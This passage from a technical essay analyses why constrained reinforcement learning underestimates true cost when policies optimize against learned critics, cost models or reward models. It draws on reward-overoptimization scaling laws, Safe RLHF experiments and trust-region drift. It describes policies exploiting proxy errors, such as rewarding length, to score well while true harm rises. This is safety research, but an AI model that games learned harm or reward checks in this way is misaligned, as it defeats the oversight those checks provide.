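In the model, a shortfall measured on one policy is also too small a margin for the next. At σ = 5 with no margin, the true cost is 28 and the designer measures a shortfall of 3. Training again with a back-off of 3 gives a true cost of 25.6, because the stricter limit selects policies whose costs are underestimated by more, and the shortfall rises to 3.6. A back-off of 3.6 gives 25.1. Each round removes 80% of the remaining excess over the limit at σ = 5, but only half of it at σ = 10.

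These numbers depend most on the assumption that high-reward policies tend to be over budget. If μ were 25, no margin would be necessary, and if it were 30, the margins would be 1.25 and 5. The numbers also depend on the errors being normal and independent of the true cost. The true cost of 25 is an average over the policies that training might settle on. The costs of individual policies have a standard deviation of 4.5 at σ = 5 and 7.1 at σ = 10, so about half exceed the budget.

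A margin of kσ suffices if the error never grows beyond the level at which the designer set k. Setting k for the worst case also works, but it makes the margin too large when the error is smaller. With k = 1.5, the margin is right at σ = 10, but at σ = 5 it lowers the true cost to 22, leaving 3 units of budget unused. A proportional margin is exactly right in a different case, where all the candidates have the same true cost and training picks the lowest estimate. That estimate falls below the true cost by a fixed multiple of σ, though the multiple grows with the number of candidates, and more optimization means more candidates. All of this assumes that critic disagreement equals σ, which is false when the critics share an error.

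### When a stricter limit raises the true cost

In the model, lowering the training limit always lowers the true cost, but by less than the designer hoped. Gao and colleagues tested whether real learned estimates behave this well by studying the reward models used to train language models.

Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of the labels to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which would be impractical with human raters. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, where the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks one.

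As optimization continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let D be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized and the initial language model. (KL divergence measures how different two probability distributions are.) The gold scores followed two simple curves:

- best-of-n: D(α − βD)
- reinforcement learning: D(α − β log D)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the first curve from data with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results of a test with n up to 60,000 well.

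They attribute the initial gap between the two scores mostly to lucky errors like those in the pool of policies. They attribute the fall in the gold score mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, because lucky errors alone cannot cause it. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, and the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

The same curve, turned upside down, creates a problem for back-offs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that as the policy moves a distance D from its starting point, the estimated cost falls as 40 − 5D while the true cost follows 40 − 5D + 0.5D².

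| Training limit | Distance D | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3 | 29.5 |
| 20 | 4 | 28.0 |
| 15 | 5 | 27.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 28.0 |
| 5 | 7 | 29.5 |

No training limit keeps the true cost within the budget of 25, and lowering the limit below 15 raises the true cost. If the last coefficient were 0.4 instead of 0.5, setting the limit 10 to 22.5 below the budget would work. If it were 0.2, a back-off of about 2.4 would be enough. The estimates are identical in all three cases, so the designer cannot use them to tell which case applies.

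*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends Gao and colleagues' 2022 results. It finds that their curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preference comparisons without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgements are the gold standard. Correcting for answer length, a well-known exploit, did not reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse.

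More labels help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a language model can safely move given M preference comparisons. They model the true rewards of possible answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation s, and let p be the share of answers relevant to any one prompt. For a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that

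gain in true reward ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second term in the minimum is there because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the quality of the rest is unknown. At best, the model can pick the top answer among the roughly 2pM relevant ones that the comparisons cover, and the maximum of that many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. With p = 1, 600 comparisons support a gain of up to 3.8s and 300,000 support up to 5.2s. The divergence at which the data start to limit the gain rises from 7.1 to 13.3, so doubling the number of labels justifies raising K by only about 0.7.

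Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, increasing M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, the square root of log M fitted the peak gold gain with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for the square root of M and 0.571 for M itself. Log M fitted almost as well (0.990), so that experiment cannot distinguish it from the square root of log M, although the latter fitted better for the larger proxies. These fits test only the size of the peak, and the rule for how K should grow rests on the theory.

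These studies measure reward without a safety constraint, so applying their results to costs is an inference. The inference seems safe when the cost is also a network trained once on comparisons, because minimizing such a score is the same as maximizing its negative.

### Language models trained against a learned cost

The cost in *Safe RLHF* comes from a learned cost model, whose errors are separate from the critic's underestimates. Optimization favours answers that the cost model scores too low, just as it favours those whose cost the critic underestimates.

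Safe RLHF updates λ from a moving average of the cost model's scores on the language model's own answers. For a robot with correct cost labels, measuring the current policy's costs cancels the critic's bias. Here the labels come from the cost model, so λ stops rising once the average score reaches the limit, whether or not the answers are harmless. Safe RLHF also penalizes divergence from a reference model, but it splits the penalty evenly between the reward and cost terms, so the penalty's strength stays the same as λ rises and the policy is optimized harder against the cost model.

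An experiment by Chittepu and colleagues comes close to a sweep over back-offs. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model at cost limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, where lower scores mean less harm. If the real budget is 0, a limit of −12 is a back-off of 12. Safe RLHF met the limit on held-out data at 0, −4 and −7 but missed it at −9 and −12. Chittepu and colleagues' own method, which adds a margin during training, met all five. Each result is a pass or fail from a single run, based on the cost model's scores. The sweep shows that stricter limits are harder to meet, but it doesn't show whether people would find the model trained at −12 less harmful than the one trained at −4.

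Their margin would not necessarily grow with the error either. It equals the standard deviation of the cost scores multiplied by

4t/√B + 2t/√n,

where B is the batch size, n is the number of held-out prompts and t is about 1.65 for a 5% failure probability. With a batch of 64, 1,000 held-out prompts and a standard deviation of 2, the margin is 1.9, and nearly all of it comes from the noise in small batches. If the language model settles into one style of answer that the cost model likes, the scores become more alike and the margin shrinks, which is the wrong direction if the cost model is mistaken about that style.

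Outside judges provide some reassurance. On 100 unseen prompts, GPT-4 rated Chittepu and colleagues' model less harmful than the Safe RLHF model in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) tests its models on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used to train or select them, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. The constrained models were substantially less harmful than the model they started from, and most versions that gave extra weight to the worst-scoring answers also beat Safe RLHF.

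So constrained training against a learned cost reduced harm as judged by measures other than that cost, at least up to the point where training stopped. Neither paper's comparison tracks judged harm during optimization, so neither can show how close training came to the point where judged harm would start to rise.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) instead keeps the language model frozen and trades reward against cost while the model writes its answer. A frozen model cannot drift across updates, but selection among its outputs can still exploit errors in the scores. Gao and colleagues found over-optimization in best-of-n sampling, which also involves no training of the model.

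### Where the error shrinks with training

The results for simulated robots are less discouraging. In Li and colleagues' five navigation tasks, their algorithm underestimated cost early in training, but the underestimate disappeared as training continued, much as it did with the correction in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*.

Fresh data probably explain the difference. A robot that exploits a cost estimate that is too low soon incurs the true cost, and its critic learns from it, whereas a frozen reward or cost model is never corrected. So whether the shortfall grows depends less on the amount of optimization than on whether true costs keep arriving from the states the current policy visits. Simulated robots get these costs at every step, agents that learn from a fixed dataset get none, and the advertising platform in Wu and colleagues'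 test could act on them only once a week.

Extra updates on the same data are a cleaner test of optimization strength because they increase optimization without adding information. Going from 1 to 20 updates per environment step did not help CAL's off-policy baselines satisfy the constraint. It should have helped if their critics were inaccurate only because they were undertrained. On the sparse costs used by Li and colleagues, 20 updates per step made CAL too cautious. Neither paper reports the critic's error at each update rate.

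None of these papers plots a back-off against the true cost over training while varying how hard the algorithm optimizes. The closest is Wu and colleagues' plot of the upper confidence bound minus the true cost. The bound is the estimate plus b, so this difference equals b − u, and the margin is sufficient whenever the difference is above zero. But the plot covers only two tasks at one value of k, with the update rate held constant.

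### Why small steps do not prevent drift

CPO and similar methods keep each update within a trust region because they predict the new policy's cost from states that the old policy visited. If the new policy acts almost like the old one, it visits almost the same states and the prediction is nearly right. The resulting guarantee, like the one for MICE, covers a single update from a policy whose cost the algorithm has just measured.

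Suppose each update raises the true cost by 0.1 more than the algorithm predicts. If the algorithm measures the cost again after every update, each new prediction starts from the true cost, and the excess stays near 0.1. If it relies on a measurement taken before the first update, the true cost is 10 higher than predicted after 100 updates, even though every update stayed within its bound.

Designers usually calibrate a margin once, on policies that training then moves away from. This applies to an offset copied from an earlier run, a k chosen on a benchmark, and a cost model trained on one set of answers. The trust region limits how far each update can move the policy, but not how far many updates can move it. With the divergence limit of 0.01 from the MICE experiments, one update can shift at most about 7% of the policy's action probability, if the limit holds in every state. After 15 updates,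 these per-update limits add up to more than 100%, so they no longer rule out any change in the policy.

Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, a policy's KL divergence from the initial language model grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, as happens when the steps keep pointing the same way. Fifty such steps with a divergence of 0.01 each add up to about 25, compared with about 0.5 if their directions were random. Proximal policy optimization, the algorithm they used, restrains change from a recent policy rather than the initial one, which slowed the drift considerably but did not stop it.

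Hamel-De le Court and colleagues object to trust regions even for a single update. They note that the accuracy of the bound depends heavily on the size of the region, and that trust-region methods do not guarantee a safe update even late in training. The bound for their own shield doesn't weaken as the policy changes, but it is useful only if the critic's error stays small in every state, including the states the policy reaches as it changes.

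### How each position responds

One way to defend a fixed offset is to cap the policy's total change instead of its change per update. The designer measures the shortfall on policies up to some distance from a reference policy, sets b to cover it, and forbids training to go further. Language-model developers already penalize this distance. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, the penalty acted like early stopping. It did not improve the gold score available at a given distance, and it widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. They also warn that distance is a poor way to compare training methods, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and a small, targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. The cap therefore needs to be calibrated separately for each method. A robot that learns from scratch also has no sensible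 reference at the start, since it would learn nothing by staying near a random policy, so the designer would have to cap the distance from a policy that has already passed a test.

A margin based on critic disagreement widens automatically when the critics diverge. Judging by the pool of policies, it should widen faster than CAL's does, in proportion to the variance rather than the standard deviation. The method of As and colleagues already adds a multiple of the variance to the cost, but to account for the gap between simulator and reality. A variance margin has no convenient unitless k, because the right multiple, (μ − d)/s², depends on how far the attractive policies exceed the budget and how much they differ. It also magnifies errors in the disagreement. If the critics' disagreement is half the true error, the margin is a quarter of what it should be.

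The designer can retune without a theory of the error by measuring the true cost after each change of policy, adjusting b, and training again. In the pool of policies this always converges, in three or four rounds at σ = 5 and more slowly at σ = 10. Retuning does not converge where the curve turns, but the designer can tell because the measured cost rises as the limit falls. It then makes sense to stop lowering the limit and repair the estimate. The final test result applies only to the policy tested, so training has to stop there.

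Supporters of correcting the estimate would keep measuring and never rely on an old calibration. Gao and colleagues work out what this could achieve for reward models. If developers collect new labels and retrain the proxy k times at equal distances, the gold score becomes

D(α − β log D + β log k),

provided that α and β stay the same and the distances add up. The peak of this curve lies k times as far from the start, so four rounds of labelling allow four times the distance before the score turns down. The gap from lucky errors, which is part of α, remains. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail once the rounds become very short.

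Lucky errors can be corrected by shrinking each policy's cost estimate towards the pool's mean before comparing it with the budget. This follows from a proof by Aouad and colleagues, whose proxy for an answer's reward is its expected true reward given all the comparisons. They show that any policy's average proxy score then equals its average true reward, however hard the policy optimizes. At σ = 10, shrinkage turns a raw estimate of 10 into 25, so the limit can stay at 25 with no back-off. But the designer has to know μ, s and σ, and a neural network's raw output is not an expected value of this kind.

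Continual correction also has to keep up with the growth in the shortfall. In the point-robot results from Liu and colleagues, the average cost over 100 episodes had a standard error of 2.4. If the shortfall grows by 0.1 per update, it takes 24 updates to grow by one standard error. A designer who can measure the cost only occasionally therefore still needs a margin large enough to cover the shortfall's growth between measurements.
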